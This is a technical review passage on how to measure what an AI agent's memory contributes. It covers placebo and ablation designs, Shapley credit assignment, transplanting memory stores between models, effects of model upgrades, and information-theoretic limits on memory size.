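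Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used a text placebo to study how memories about a user affect an agent's choice of sources. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question came with the same ten search results in every run. Some runs included a memory that the user liked a certain publisher or belonged to a certain party. The placebo was the sentence "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk."

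Averaged over the six models, the placebo, a memory about houseplants, had no detectable effect on any of five measures. A memory naming a publisher made that publisher more likely to appear among the first three citations, by 33 to 39 percentage points compared with no memory and 35 to 37 compared with the placebo. Comparing with no memory measures the effect of adding the whole memory, while comparing with the placebo isolates the effect of its content, because both runs contain a memory. The choice of comparison changed the conclusion for a memory that the user is a Democrat, which produced no clear shift towards left-leaning publishers compared with no memory but a small, detectable one compared with the placebo.

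Two models seemed to react to the houseplant. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cited the chosen right-leaning publisher 20 points more often. But six models and five measures give 30 comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance alone. Hagar measured behaviour, not capability, but the same control works for both.

### Dividing credit between components

Experimenters also use ablations to find out which parts of a memory system matter. They usually remove one part at a time, which can mislead them when the parts overlap. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng et al., 2026) describes a memory for long conversations with three layers. The bottom layer keeps every exchange word for word. When similar exchanges recur, a model summarizes them, then compares the summary with the original exchanges and saves, as separate facts, important details that the summary left out.

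The full system scored 81.10% on LoCoMo, a recall test based on ten long conversations. Its score fell by 1.2 points to 79.94% without the summaries, by 10.5 points to 70.58% without the facts, and by 29.2 points to 51.88% without the original exchanges. Dai and colleagues point out that the facts can partly replace missing summaries, so the small drop from removing only the summaries is a poor measure of their value.

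Much of the summaries' benefit also came earlier, when the model used them to decide which facts to save. When the researchers removed the summaries from both fact extraction and question answering, the score fell by 6.9 points to 74.22%. This drop was almost six times as large as the one from hiding the summaries only during question answering.

Conversely, adding the losses from removing each component overstates memory's contribution when an agent needs several components at once. Liu, Guo and colleagues' mobile-testing agent passed all 12 runs on a set of difficult tasks with its full memory and none without memory. It failed all 12 when only its stored facts about the apps were hidden, all 12 when only its stored procedures were hidden, and 6 when only its records of earlier runs were hidden. These losses add up to 30 passes, although memory contributed only 12.

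Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide credit by averaging what each component adds over every order in which an experimenter could add the components. Suppose a system with summaries and facts has these invented scores:

| Memory available | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Summaries only | 70 |
| Facts only | 75 |
| Both | 80 |

Removing the summaries from the full system lowers the score by 5 points and removing the facts lowers it by 10, which accounts for only 15 of the 40 points that memory adds. The Shapley calculation averages each component's contribution over both orders of adding them. The summaries add 30 points if added first and 5 if added second, for an average of 17.5. The facts add 35 or 10, for an average of 22.5. The two averages sum to 40.

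*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula. If M is the set of components and v(K) is the score with only the components in K, then the share of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|K|! × (|M| − |K| − 1)! / |M|!] × [v(K with i) − v(K)], summed over every set K that leaves out i

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, components with the same effect get the same share, a component that never changes the score gets nothing, and a component's share of the summed score from two tests equals the sum of its shares on each.

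The method also works for harmful memories. Suppose that two notes contain the same outdated price. Deleting either one leaves the error in place, so removing one note at a time makes both look harmless. *MeClear* (2026) proves this for any two memories that cause the same harm. Averaging over all orders attributes half the harm to each note. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes MemLens, which uses Shapley values to decide which memories to keep, and warns that the number of times an agent uses a memory doesn't measure how much the memory contributes.

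The main obstacle is that each additional component doubles the number of combinations to test. RecMem's three layers would require eight scores, and removing one layer at a time provides only four. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, including a working memory that lasted for one task. With Llama-3.1-8B, memory's Shapley value was −0.016 on questions that combine several facts and +0.015 on school mathematics. Both values are small, and the first wasn't statistically significant.

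Memory's effect also varied with the other components. In mathematics, it raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.38 when the agent had tools and reviewed its own work. When the agent also had instructions to reason step by step, memory lowered accuracy from 0.43 to 0.42. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, so neither difference is reliable.

To find out how much a particular agent would lose without its memory, it is better to remove the whole memory and measure the drop in performance than to compute a Shapley value. Shapley values average over combinations of components that nobody would deploy, such as a memory attached to an agent without tools. They are more useful for comparing the parts of a system.

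### Repeated runs and independent tasks

The mobile-testing agent's 12 passes against 0 look decisive. Liu, Guo and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.000488, or 2 × (1/2)¹². This is the chance that all 12 pairs of runs would favour the same version if memory made no difference and each pair were equally likely to favour either one.

But the 12 runs consist of four tasks repeated three times each. An agent that remembers the route to a screen will probably find it on every attempt, and an agent that gets stuck without the route will probably get stuck every time. The second and third attempts therefore add little evidence about other tasks. If each task counts once, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With fewer than six independent tasks, the probability in this test can't fall below that threshold, even if the agent does better with memory on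 all of them.

Liu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affects a larger comparison. The agent passed 18 of 18 runs with memory and 3 of 18 without, and they report a p-value of 0.000061. That calculation counts each run separately, but the runs cover only six tasks. If each task counted once, the p-value would be at least 0.031.

A simpler agent without memory passed all 12 runs by examining the screen more often, taking an average of six screenshots per run compared with 3.5 for the agent with memory. So these tasks don't require memory. The multi-agent program failed without its memory because it had no other way to find the route.

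Repeated runs are necessary for measuring noise. In Ming Liu's first run on the questions that combine several facts, an agent with only tools scored 0.284, but its average over ten random seeds was 0.233. An experimenter needs more tasks, however, to find out whether a result extends to other tasks. Son and colleagues resample whole datasets first and then the questions within them, because questions from the same dataset have a similar format and difficulty. Hagar resampled repeated runs within the same five election questions, so the margins of error don't cover how much the effect might vary with other election questions. The main results did hold when any one question was dropped.

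Before running an ablation, an experimenter can estimate its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A common rule is that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Son and colleagues' overall interval implies a standard error of about 1.5 points, so their experiment could reliably detect an average gain of about four points. For the 138 questions on which recall could return something, the standard error is about 3 points, so the detectable gain is more than eight points. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent observations. RecMem scores 79.94% without summaries, 1.2 points below the full system. That score is an average of three runs, but all three use the same ten conversations, so they are not three independent sets of observations.

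## Experiments that move one agent's memory into another

Switching an agent's memory off shows how much the agent loses without it. Copying the memory into an agent that never did the earlier tasks shows whether the memory itself contains the useful information. The meaning of the result depends on which model receives the memory.

Suppose the receiving agent is a fresh copy, with the same model and software but no history. The transplant then tests whether the store holds everything the agent learned. If the experienced agent scores 0.70 on new tasks, a fresh copy scores 0.40, and a fresh copy with the experienced agent's notes scores 0.64, the notes account for 0.24 of the 0.30 advantage, or 80%. In general,

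carried share = (fresh with store − fresh) / (experienced − fresh)

The two agents have identical weights, so the other 20% is either noise or the result of state kept elsewhere, such as old conversations, leftover files or database changes.

If the receiving agent runs a different model, the transplant tests whether the content is useful to a model other than the one that wrote it. A low share is then harder to explain, because the new reader may misunderstand the notes, be unable to carry out their advice, or already know what they contain. It helps to let the reader build its own store on the same tasks and use its score with that store as the "experienced" score. Comparison with a shuffled store, like the one in Luo and colleagues' ablation, can show whether the reader benefits from these particular notes or from any notes of that kind.

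The carried share is unreliable when the experienced agent has only a small advantage. In the example above, an error of 0.03 in the score with the notes changes the share by 10 percentage points. If the advantage were 0.05 instead of 0.30, the same error would change the share by 60 points. If experience doesn't help at all, the share has no meaning.

### Reading a writer-by-reader table

Testing every combination of writer and reader gives a table like this one, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

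| Memory store | Model A reads | Model B reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Written by A | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Written by B | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Within each column, the same model reads the memory store, so differences come from the store. Model B gains 0.20 from its own notes and 0.06 from A's, so A's notes provide 30% of the gain B gets from its own. Model A gains 0.20 from its own notes and 0.15 from B's, so B's notes provide 75%.

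The row with no store is essential because it shows how much the notes add. Suppose B scores 0.50 with no notes, 0.56 with A's notes and 0.70 with its own. A's notes then provide 30% of the gain that B's own notes provide. Without the 0.50 baseline, an experimenter could only report that B keeps 80% of its performance with A's notes, which is correct but includes what B can do without notes.

### Transplants that keep the model the same

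Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues tested an early memory transfer between agents in *Voyager* (2023). The Voyager agent plays Minecraft using GPT-4 and saves each working routine as a short program in a skill library. The researchers gave this library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that also used GPT-4, and asked it to make four unfamiliar items in a new world. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it.

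Voyager itself succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, so most of its lead over AutoGPT came from the rest of its software, such as the way it checks its own work. The library mainly made Voyager faster. Calculating a carried share of a third from the 12 successes with the library would therefore be misleading. To measure a carried share, the experimenter has to keep the agent's software the same as well as its model.

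*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to study behaviour. Fifty agents with different personas, all running the same model, chatted on three simulated social platforms and kept their own notes. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and later copied its memory into ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also copied ordinary agents' memories into the authoritarian one. They then used personality tests with 105 measures to assess how far each recipient had moved towards its donor.

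Across twenty pairs of donor and recipient, replacing the recipient's memory with the donor's moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor. Replacing the persona moved it almost as far. The two effects add up to more than 100% because an agent's persona influences what it writes down, so they overlap.

These results show changes in behaviour, but no agent got better at a task. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, whose memory may be unusually influential. In a separate test, researchers swapped two agents' saved state and restarted the live world. Each agent behaved like the other from its next turn, but the swap included the conversation history as well as the notes. Still, the tests suggest that copying a memory store to transfer skills may also change how the receiving agent behaves.

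### Notes and records after a change of model

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* by Ankit Goyal and Jaideep Ray tests what happens when a new model inherits an old model's memory. They generated 48 histories of scripted events, each with 160 questions about facts, changes, contradictions and relationships. The answers were random codes that no model could have learned in training. Two small models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote memory stores from the same histories, then read their own stores and each other's.

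The stores came in two formats. For free-form notes, the model summarised the history in its own words, using at most 128 KiB. For fixed-schema records, it filled in entries with set fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Format | Reader | Own store | Inherited store | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.62 | 47.53 | +9.91 |
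| Notes | Qwen | 47.19 | 33.91 | −13.28 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.56 | 84.45 | −0.11 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.78 | 98.80 | +0.02 |

Llama and Qwen both scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and between 34% and 38% with Llama's, so who wrote the notes mattered far more than whether a model was reading its own. This seems to be mainly because Qwen writes better notes. In a preliminary check with a larger limit, Qwen's notes preserved 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's preserved 64.5% despite being longer.

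Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether inherited notes are worse on average across both directions. They found no average penalty, because a large gain in one direction cancelled out a large loss in the other. Someone deciding whether to replace Llama with Qwen needs the result for that direction rather than the average.

They measure how well a store survives the change as follows:

retained performance = (score with inherited store − chance) / (score with own store − chance)

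By this formula, Qwen retains about 72% of its performance with Llama's notes, and Llama retains about 126% with Qwen's. The formula compares one store with another, so it measures portability rather than how much memory contributes. The difference doesn't matter in this study, because an agent with no store can only guess and scores about zero. But on tasks that a model can partly do unaided, retained performance can be high even when the inherited store adds almost nothing.

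The same data show how much of the history each format preserves for the model that wrote it. With the complete transcript in its context window, Llama answered 71% of the questions and Qwen 91%. If those count as the experienced agents' scores, each model's own notes preserve a little over half of the advantage. The fixed-schema records provide more than the full advantage (119% for Llama and 108% for Qwen), because looking up a field is easier than searching a long transcript. But Goyal and Ray built the schema from the same fields they used to generate the events, and few real tasks would fit a schema so well.

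To find out where the notes failed, the researchers tested each reader again with the exact entries that should contain the answer, and then with the original event. These scores divide the loss into three parts:

retrieval loss = score with the right entries − normal score

writing loss = score with the original event − score with the right entries

reading loss = 1 − score with the original event

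With notes, the readers fell 58.4 points short of a perfect score. Writing accounted for 46.7 of those points, retrieval for 3.6 and reading for 8.1. With a third format, in which the transcript was cut into chunks and searched, they fell 45.0 points short, with 36.4 from retrieval, 0.5 from storage and 8.1 from reading. Chunks keep the original words, so almost nothing is lost in storage, but the search often returns the wrong ones. Asking the new model to rewrite inherited notes in its own style didn't help, which also suggests that the main problem was missing facts rather than unfamiliar wording.

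This is the clearest evidence available on where information gets lost when one agent's memory is moved into another, but it comes from two small models answering questions about scripted facts. It doesn't test whether the transferred memory improves an agent's skill.

In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for models reading their own notes. Seven models used their own and one another's notes to answer questions that require combining several facts. The notes lasted for only one question, so they were not persistent memory. Pairs in which the same model wrote and read the notes scored 13.7 points higher than mixed pairs on one dataset and 25.9 points higher on the other, on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the correct answer. Each dataset supplied only 34 questions. The comparison did not include models working without notes, so the carried share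 cannot be calculated from it.

The researchers then trained two small language models to rewrite the notes, one adapting them to the writer and the other to the reader. Matching pairs no longer had an advantage, and the average score rose from 29.7 to 57.3 on one dataset and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the other. Rewriting may have helped here but not in Goyal and Ray's study because these notes were short hints about a single question, whereas notes that compress a long history may omit the answer, which rewriting can't restore.

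### Stores from stronger and weaker models

A weak model that inherits a strong model's memory might gain abilities it couldn't have acquired through its own experience. This possibility matters to anyone who wants to limit what an agent can learn, but the evidence for it is mixed.

In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a store of procedures with GPT-4o and gave it to the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. On a travel planning test, the smaller model's task completion rose by 5% and it took 1.6 fewer steps on average. It also improved on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They didn't test the smaller model with a store it had built itself, so we can't tell whether the gains depended on GPT-4o's ability or whether its own store would have helped as much.

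Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison in *MemCollab*, and the stronger model's memory hurt the smaller models' performance. They summarised the problem-solving attempts of a 32-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-32B) and gave the summaries to two smaller models. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over two mathematics and two programming tests.

| Reader | No memory | Own memory | Larger model's memory | Joint memory |
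|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7 | 45.6 | 36.3 | 53.9 |

Compared with having no memory, both small models did better with their own memory and worse with the larger model's. The carried share is therefore negative, about −0.8 for Qwen and −1.4 for Llama. With the larger model's memory, Qwen's score fell from 42.7% to 34.1% on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 52.2% to 50.6% on MATH500, a mathematics test, but rose by about one point on each of the other two tests.

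Chang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's memory mixes knowledge about the problems with that model's habits for solving them, which don't suit a smaller model. That is plausible, but some of the harm may come from how the memories are built, whichever model supplies the attempts. Even a memory built from Llama's own attempts lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 73.0% to 63.2%.

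For the joint memory in the last column, a small model and the larger one attempt the same training problems. The system compares a preferred attempt, usually the larger model's, with the other one and stores a rule about what to do and what to avoid. This worked much better than copying the larger model's memory, but the joint memory doesn't come entirely from another model, because its rules draw on the small model's own mistakes. The comparison may matter more than the second model. When Qwen2.5-7B built its memory by comparing its own attempts, it scored 73.3% on HumanEval, almost as high as with the joint memory (74.4%).

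Memory transplants have given coding agents small gains. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three models save general lessons from coding tasks and use them on other coding benchmarks. They also report each model's score without memory, so readers can calculate both retained performance and the carried share. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks.

| Reader | Writer | No memory | Writer's memory | Own memory | Score retained | Advantage carried |
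|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 95% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder | 0.515 | 0.528 | 0.543 | 97% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | 0.486 | 0.501 | 0.511 | 98% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5-mini | 0.402 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 100% | 100% |

With DeepSeek's lessons, GPT-5-mini keeps 95% of the score it gets with its own lessons, but only 11% of the advantage its own lessons give it. Such shares of the advantage are rough because they divide one difference of a point or two by another, and Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores. It is safer to conclude that no transplant lowered the average score and none did better than the receiving agent's own memory.

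Experience from other agents can also be more useful than an agent's own. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a private store and a shared one to which every agent contributed. On 301 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna answered 145 correctly without memory, 141 with only their private stores, 153 with only the shared store and 157 with both. Compared with agents that had both, those without the shared store answered 16 fewer questions correctly and those without private stores 4 fewer, although Li and colleagues write that private experience contributed more.

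The carried share would be meaningless here, because private experience made the agents slightly worse, which makes the denominator negative. Five other memory methods also scored below the agents without memory. The differences are so small that the ranking might change in another run. However, when agents share a store, an agent may still have memories to use after its private notes are wiped.

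### Replacing the model during a deployment

In all of these experiments, a finished store passes to a new reader. In a deployed agent, the new model also takes over maintaining the store. Zhu, Ro and colleagues simulated this in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), using ten memory systems in six settings, such as an assistant that tracks someone's budget and diet. At session 30 of 50, they replaced the model that maintained the memory and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the old model.

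They measured how much the replacement increased the share of stored facts that had disappeared by session 50. A negative number means that the agent kept more facts after the replacement. For the seven systems that save separate entries and search them, the increase was between −0.01 and 0.03, so the replacement made almost no difference. For the other three, which keep one body of text in the prompt and rewrite it as they go, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.64.

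The largest loss, 0.64, was in a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been consolidating. When each model used this system without interruption, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts by the end and the newer Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most rewritten memories move towards the level the new model would have reached on its own, and that a stronger model can be worse at consolidating memory. A developer who upgrades an agent's model may therefore erase part of what the agent has learned without editing the store directly.

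These figures measure what remains in the store, not how well the agent performs. A system that never rewrites its old entries can lose almost none of them by this measure, even if the new model can't use them.

Replacing the search model can cause losses too. Memory systems often find entries by converting text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and vectors from different models aren't comparable. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the model that produces the vectors, accuracy rose by 11.90 points if they converted the whole store to the new vectors, but by only 4.96 points if they converted half of it, even though the stored text was the same. The system gave no warning of the problem.

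Saved transcripts can be used to recover the performance a model loses by inheriting another model's notes. Goyal and Ray counted notes as repaired if they gave the new model at least 90% of the performance it would have had with notes of its own. Rewriting the inherited notes did not repair them for any history. Rebuilding them from the original transcript repaired them for 34 of 48 histories when Qwen did the rebuilding, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama repaired none, because it reached its output limit before finishing. Deleting an agent's notes but keeping its transcripts may therefore remove much less capability than it seems to.

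### When abstract lessons transfer and raw records do not

Which kind of memory transfers better depends on what changes between the writer's situation and the reader's. Raw records transfer well when only the model changes. Goyal and Ray's two models answered 71% and 91% of the questions from the complete transcript, but both scored below 48% with notes, whichever model had written them. A transcript is useful to a new reader because no one had to guess which facts that reader would need.

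Raw records also do well when the new tasks take place in the same environment as the old ones. Fang and colleagues compared complete records of earlier runs with short scripts that a model had written from them. On ALFWorld's test tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 42.1% of the time without memory, 56.4% with scripts, 74.3% with complete records and 77.9% with both. The four conditions ranked in the same order for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. Fang and colleagues argue that scripts generalise better to new tasks, but complete records scored higher than scripts in these tests. ALFWorld's household tasks share commands and take place in similar rooms, so an agent can copy many of the old steps.

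The order reverses when the tasks are of a different kind. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks, each time giving it only memories from the other five. The benchmarks ranged from short programming puzzles to repairing large projects and reproducing scientific results. The score is the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Memory from other benchmarks | Average score |
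|---|---|
| None | 0.523 |
| Complete record of commands and results | 0.534 |
| Selected sequence of commands | 0.538 |
| Summary of what happened and why | 0.546 |
| General lesson | 0.560 |

More abstract memories helped more, though the differences are small. General lessons produced their largest gain on the machine-learning research benchmark, where the score rose from 0.667 to 0.750. That gain appears to be a single extra task, since all the scores on that benchmark are multiples of one twelfth. Complete records lowered the score on that benchmark and on one for command-line tasks.

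A comparison within one format gives some further support. Kim and colleagues asked a model to guess which task each general lesson came from, and used its accuracy to measure how specific the lesson was. The least specific lessons gave an average score of 0.534 and the most specific 0.523, a difference of only 0.011.

The lessons that helped were mostly about how to work. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the tasks that the agent solved only with memory, it attributed 5.5% of the benefit to a strategy for a particular algorithm. More often, the useful lesson was to inspect the files first, make small changes, or follow the required output format. In one case, a lesson about writing quick tests, drawn from a programming puzzle, helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a large web framework. By contrast, an agent ran into an error when it followed the complete record of a house price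 prediction task while working on a different task.

General lessons can mislead as well. Some agents that had learned to test their own work relied on superficial checks and missed what the task required. A lesson can also be too demanding for the agent that receives it, which may be why the larger model's advice hurt the smaller models in Chang and colleagues' study.

The evidence favours abstract lessons when the files, commands or programming language change but the way of working stays the same, and when the agent reading them can follow them. Lessons can't replace records when the next task depends on a particular fact. An agent that has learned to inspect a database before querying it will probably work more carefully in any database, but it still has to find out that a particular database uses the code g2 for electronics.

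## What theory predicts about memory size and capability

Facts and general lessons also need different amounts of space. Each code in a database takes up its own space, but a lesson about inspecting databases takes one line, however many databases the agent encounters. Information theory makes this difference exact, showing that the size of a memory store strictly limits some abilities and barely limits others.

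### What a bit count limits

Suppose an agent has to answer n yes/no questions. The answers are unrelated to one another, yes and no are equally likely, and nothing in the model's training reveals them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the smallest store that can keep the average error below δ:

bits needed ≥ n × [1 − h(δ)], where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂ (1 − δ)

The function h is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a yes/no outcome. For an error rate of 10%, h(0.1) is about 0.469, so storing 1,000 answers takes at least 1,000 × (1 − 0.469) = 531 bits. A more capable model doesn't lower this minimum, because it has nothing to infer the answers from. An agent that stores 800 answers and guesses the other 200 also gets about 10% wrong, but it uses 800 bits. Getting close to 531 requires a code that spreads the errors over all the answers.

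Suppose the questions are whether to approve each of 1,000 refunds, and the shop approves every request made within 30 days of purchase. That one rule is enough to answer all 1,000 questions, and would be enough for a million more, even though the list of answers may look just as irregular. If 20 cases are exceptions, recording which 20 takes roughly another 140 bits. An agent allowed a 10% error rate can leave the exceptions out, since they are only 2% of the cases.

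The bound is measured in bits of information, but agents store text. If each one-bit answer takes up a line of ten tokens, 1,000 answers fill 10,000 tokens but contain 1,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so the same space could in principle hold about 166,000 answers, although a language model would struggle to read such a dense code.

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general limit. Their agent can't consult its whole history, so it predicts the next answer Y from a stored summary S:

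error with no data − error with ideal use of S = I(Y; S) ≤ H(S)

Here H(S) is the amount of information in the summary, and I(Y; S) is the part of that information that helps predict the next answer. Error is how far a prediction falls short of the best possible prediction from the full history, measured in the same units. Memory therefore cannot reduce the error by more than the amount of information it holds.

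The size of a large memory store is a poor guide to how much it can improve a single prediction. A yes/no answer contains at most one bit, so the store can remove at most one bit of error from a prediction of that answer, whether it holds a thousand bits or a billion. A bit of error also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of capability. One bit might identify which of two commands would destroy a project's files, or only which of two greetings a customer prefers.

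The theorem also assumes that the agent uses what it has stored as well as possible. Kumar and colleagues call the error that remains under this assumption informational, and any further error inferential. The agents Mishra and Mishra observed made inferential errors when they acted on an old refund amount despite having the current one in their context window. A bigger store won't reliably reduce inferential errors, and may add to them if it brings more conflicting text into the context window.

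Kumar and colleagues point out that searching a larger external store takes more work in practice, so a limit on computation also limits how much stored information an agent can use, even though the store can in principle grow without more computation per step. An agent can also make up for a small store by relearning. In their example, electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons, and an agent with room for only one pattern relearns the current one when the season changes. It performs worse only while relearning, and this loss may be small if the seasons are long. However, they measure success by average reward over an infinite future, which does not penalize a slow start of any finite length. This is a serious omission if the goal is to know how soon an agent will become capable.

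### Storing only what a decision needs

An agent rarely needs to reproduce its past exactly. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect compression, asks how few bits are enough when some loss is acceptable. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) gives the example of shrinking an image without spoiling how it looks. If X is the original, X̂ the compressed version and D the greatest average loss allowed, then

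rate(D) = the smallest I(X; X̂) for which the average loss is at most D

The entropy bound is a case of this, with wrong answers as the loss. It also shows a general property of the function: under ideal compression, returns to storage diminish from the start. Reducing the error on 1,000 facts from 50%, which is guessing, to 10% takes 531 bits. Reducing it from 10% to zero takes another 469.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, apply the theory to agents that choose actions, and define the loss as the reward an agent gives up by not taking the best one. They show that finding a good enough action never takes more information about the environment than finding the best. For example, if 1,024 tools are equally likely to be the best for a job, identifying the best one takes 10 bits. If the tools come in 16 families, and every member of the right family does nearly as well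 as the best tool, 4 bits are enough. At each step of their algorithm, the agent chooses what to learn by picking a target that minimises the bits required plus a penalty for lost reward. The designer sets only the weight of the penalty.

A later survey by the same two researchers and others, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound for an agent that can acquire only C bits about its environment. Dividing the published bound by the number of episodes T gives

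average loss per episode ≤ √(ΓC/T) + 2(L + 1)√D(C)

L is the number of steps in an episode, D(C) is the smallest distortion achievable with C bits, and Γ is a constant that relates the reward lost in exploring to the information gained. The first term is the loss from having to learn, and a hundredfold increase in episodes cuts it to a tenth. The second is the loss from limited capacity, which doesn't shrink with time. More capacity raises the first term and lowers the second, so extra capacity matters most in a long deployment. The result guarantees a minimum level of performance for a limited agent, but someone who wants to restrict an agent needs a guaranteed maximum.

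The assumptions also don't closely match a language model with a folder of notes. C measures the information an agent acquires, which can be far less than the size of its files. The agent starts with explicit probabilities for every possible environment and updates them correctly. Arumugam and Van Roy further assume that the environment never changes and that actions have no delayed consequences. The survey allows delayed consequences but still has the agent learn about a single fixed environment. Neither theory covers a database whose tables change halfway through the series, or an agent that writes down something false.

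*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) brings the same approach closer to real agents. It gives an agent a fixed number of memory states and examines which histories can share one. Histories can share a state for a given question if a single answer is close to the best for all of them. For example, two conversations about quite different products can share a state if both customers are owed a refund, but if one customer has already been paid, the conversations need separate states even when they are almost identical. The number of states required depends on how many situations call for different decisions, not on the length of the history.

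Similarity is therefore a poor way to decide what to keep. On the recall test LoCoMo, the method built on this theory found 83% of the evidence needed to answer its questions, compared with 66% for retrieval by description under the same budget. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so practical systems will usually fall short of the theoretical optimum.

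This limit applies to what the agent reads, because the system sees the full history and the question before it chooses a memory state. One bit is then enough for any yes/no question. But a store written before anyone knows which of 1,000 unrelated questions will come up still needs 531 bits. An agent that reads little from memory can therefore still perform very well if it can search a large archive well, and the theory puts no limit on the archive.

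### How demand determines the value of more storage

So far, every fact has been equally likely to matter. In most work, an agent needs a few items constantly and a great many hardly ever. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* models this by ranking items from most to least needed and assuming that demand for the i-th item is proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1. If the agent stores the K most needed items, the share of requests it can't serve is the demand for everything further down the list:

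uncovered demand ∝ K^(−(s − 1))

The value of extra storage depends heavily on s, as these calculations from the formula show.

| s | Reduction in uncovered demand from doubling the store | Growth in the store needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 75% | 1.4 times |

With s = 2, demand is concentrated on a few items, so a modest store covers most of it. With s = 1.2, rare items together make up a large part of the work, and the agent has to store far more to serve them. Doubling the store adds the same number of tokens in both workloads, but the effect is small in one and large in the other.

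The model assumes that the agent has already seen every item, knows which ones it will need most, and always finds the one it is looking for. It also assumes that all items are the same size, each request needs exactly one, and every failure counts equally. Real agents have to guess future demand, and a procedure they use once a year may be the most important thing they know. General rules also fit the model badly, because one rule can serve thousands of requests that would otherwise each need their own item.

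### The Memory Scaling Law

Storage is only one of the things an agent can run short of. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a Memory Scaling Law with four resources:

- E is experience, the amount the agent has encountered.
- B is capacity, the most it may keep in its store.
- R is the read budget for each query.
- U is the computation available for writing and maintenance, which includes indexing, revising and consolidating entries.

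The proposed law is

ε* − ε∞ ≈ the largest of aⱼ × xⱼ^(−αⱼ), taken over the resources j that are in short supply

Here ε* is the lowest expected error that any permitted memory method can achieve. The error that would remain with unlimited resources is ε∞, which depends on the model and the tasks. Each xⱼ is the amount of a resource relative to a reference amount, such as B/B₀ for capacity. The extra error when that resource is limited to its reference amount is aⱼ, and αⱼ determines how fast this error falls as the resource grows. Under the coverage model, α for capacity is s − 1.

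Because only the largest term counts, the scarcest resource determines the error. Suppose an invented agent has plenty of experience and maintenance, a storage term of 0.20/x and a reading term of 0.05/√x. At the reference amounts, its extra error is 0.20. Doubling the store lowers it to 0.10, and doubling again lowers it to 0.05. More storage then doesn't help, because the reading term is also 0.05. If the developer quadruples the read budget, the reading term falls to 0.025, and one more doubling of the store lowers the extra error to 0.025.

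An experimenter who varies only the size of the store may see the gain level off and conclude that the agent has got all it can from memory, when the real limit is how much of the store it can read at once. For example, in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026), success dipped when the store reached 30 experiences and the agent could read only two at a time, but recovered when it could read more. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise finds very small gains beyond a moderate store size, while retrieval keeps using more resources.

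The law also predicts how much storage an agent needs to maintain its performance as it takes on new kinds of work. The required capacity grows as E^ν. For independent facts, ν is about 1, so a hundred times the experience needs a hundred times the storage, and a fixed store would limit the agent more and more. If the experience shares enough structure to make ν = 0.5, ten times the storage is enough. If the same few rules keep recurring, the requirement may stop growing, and a fixed store might never limit the agent.

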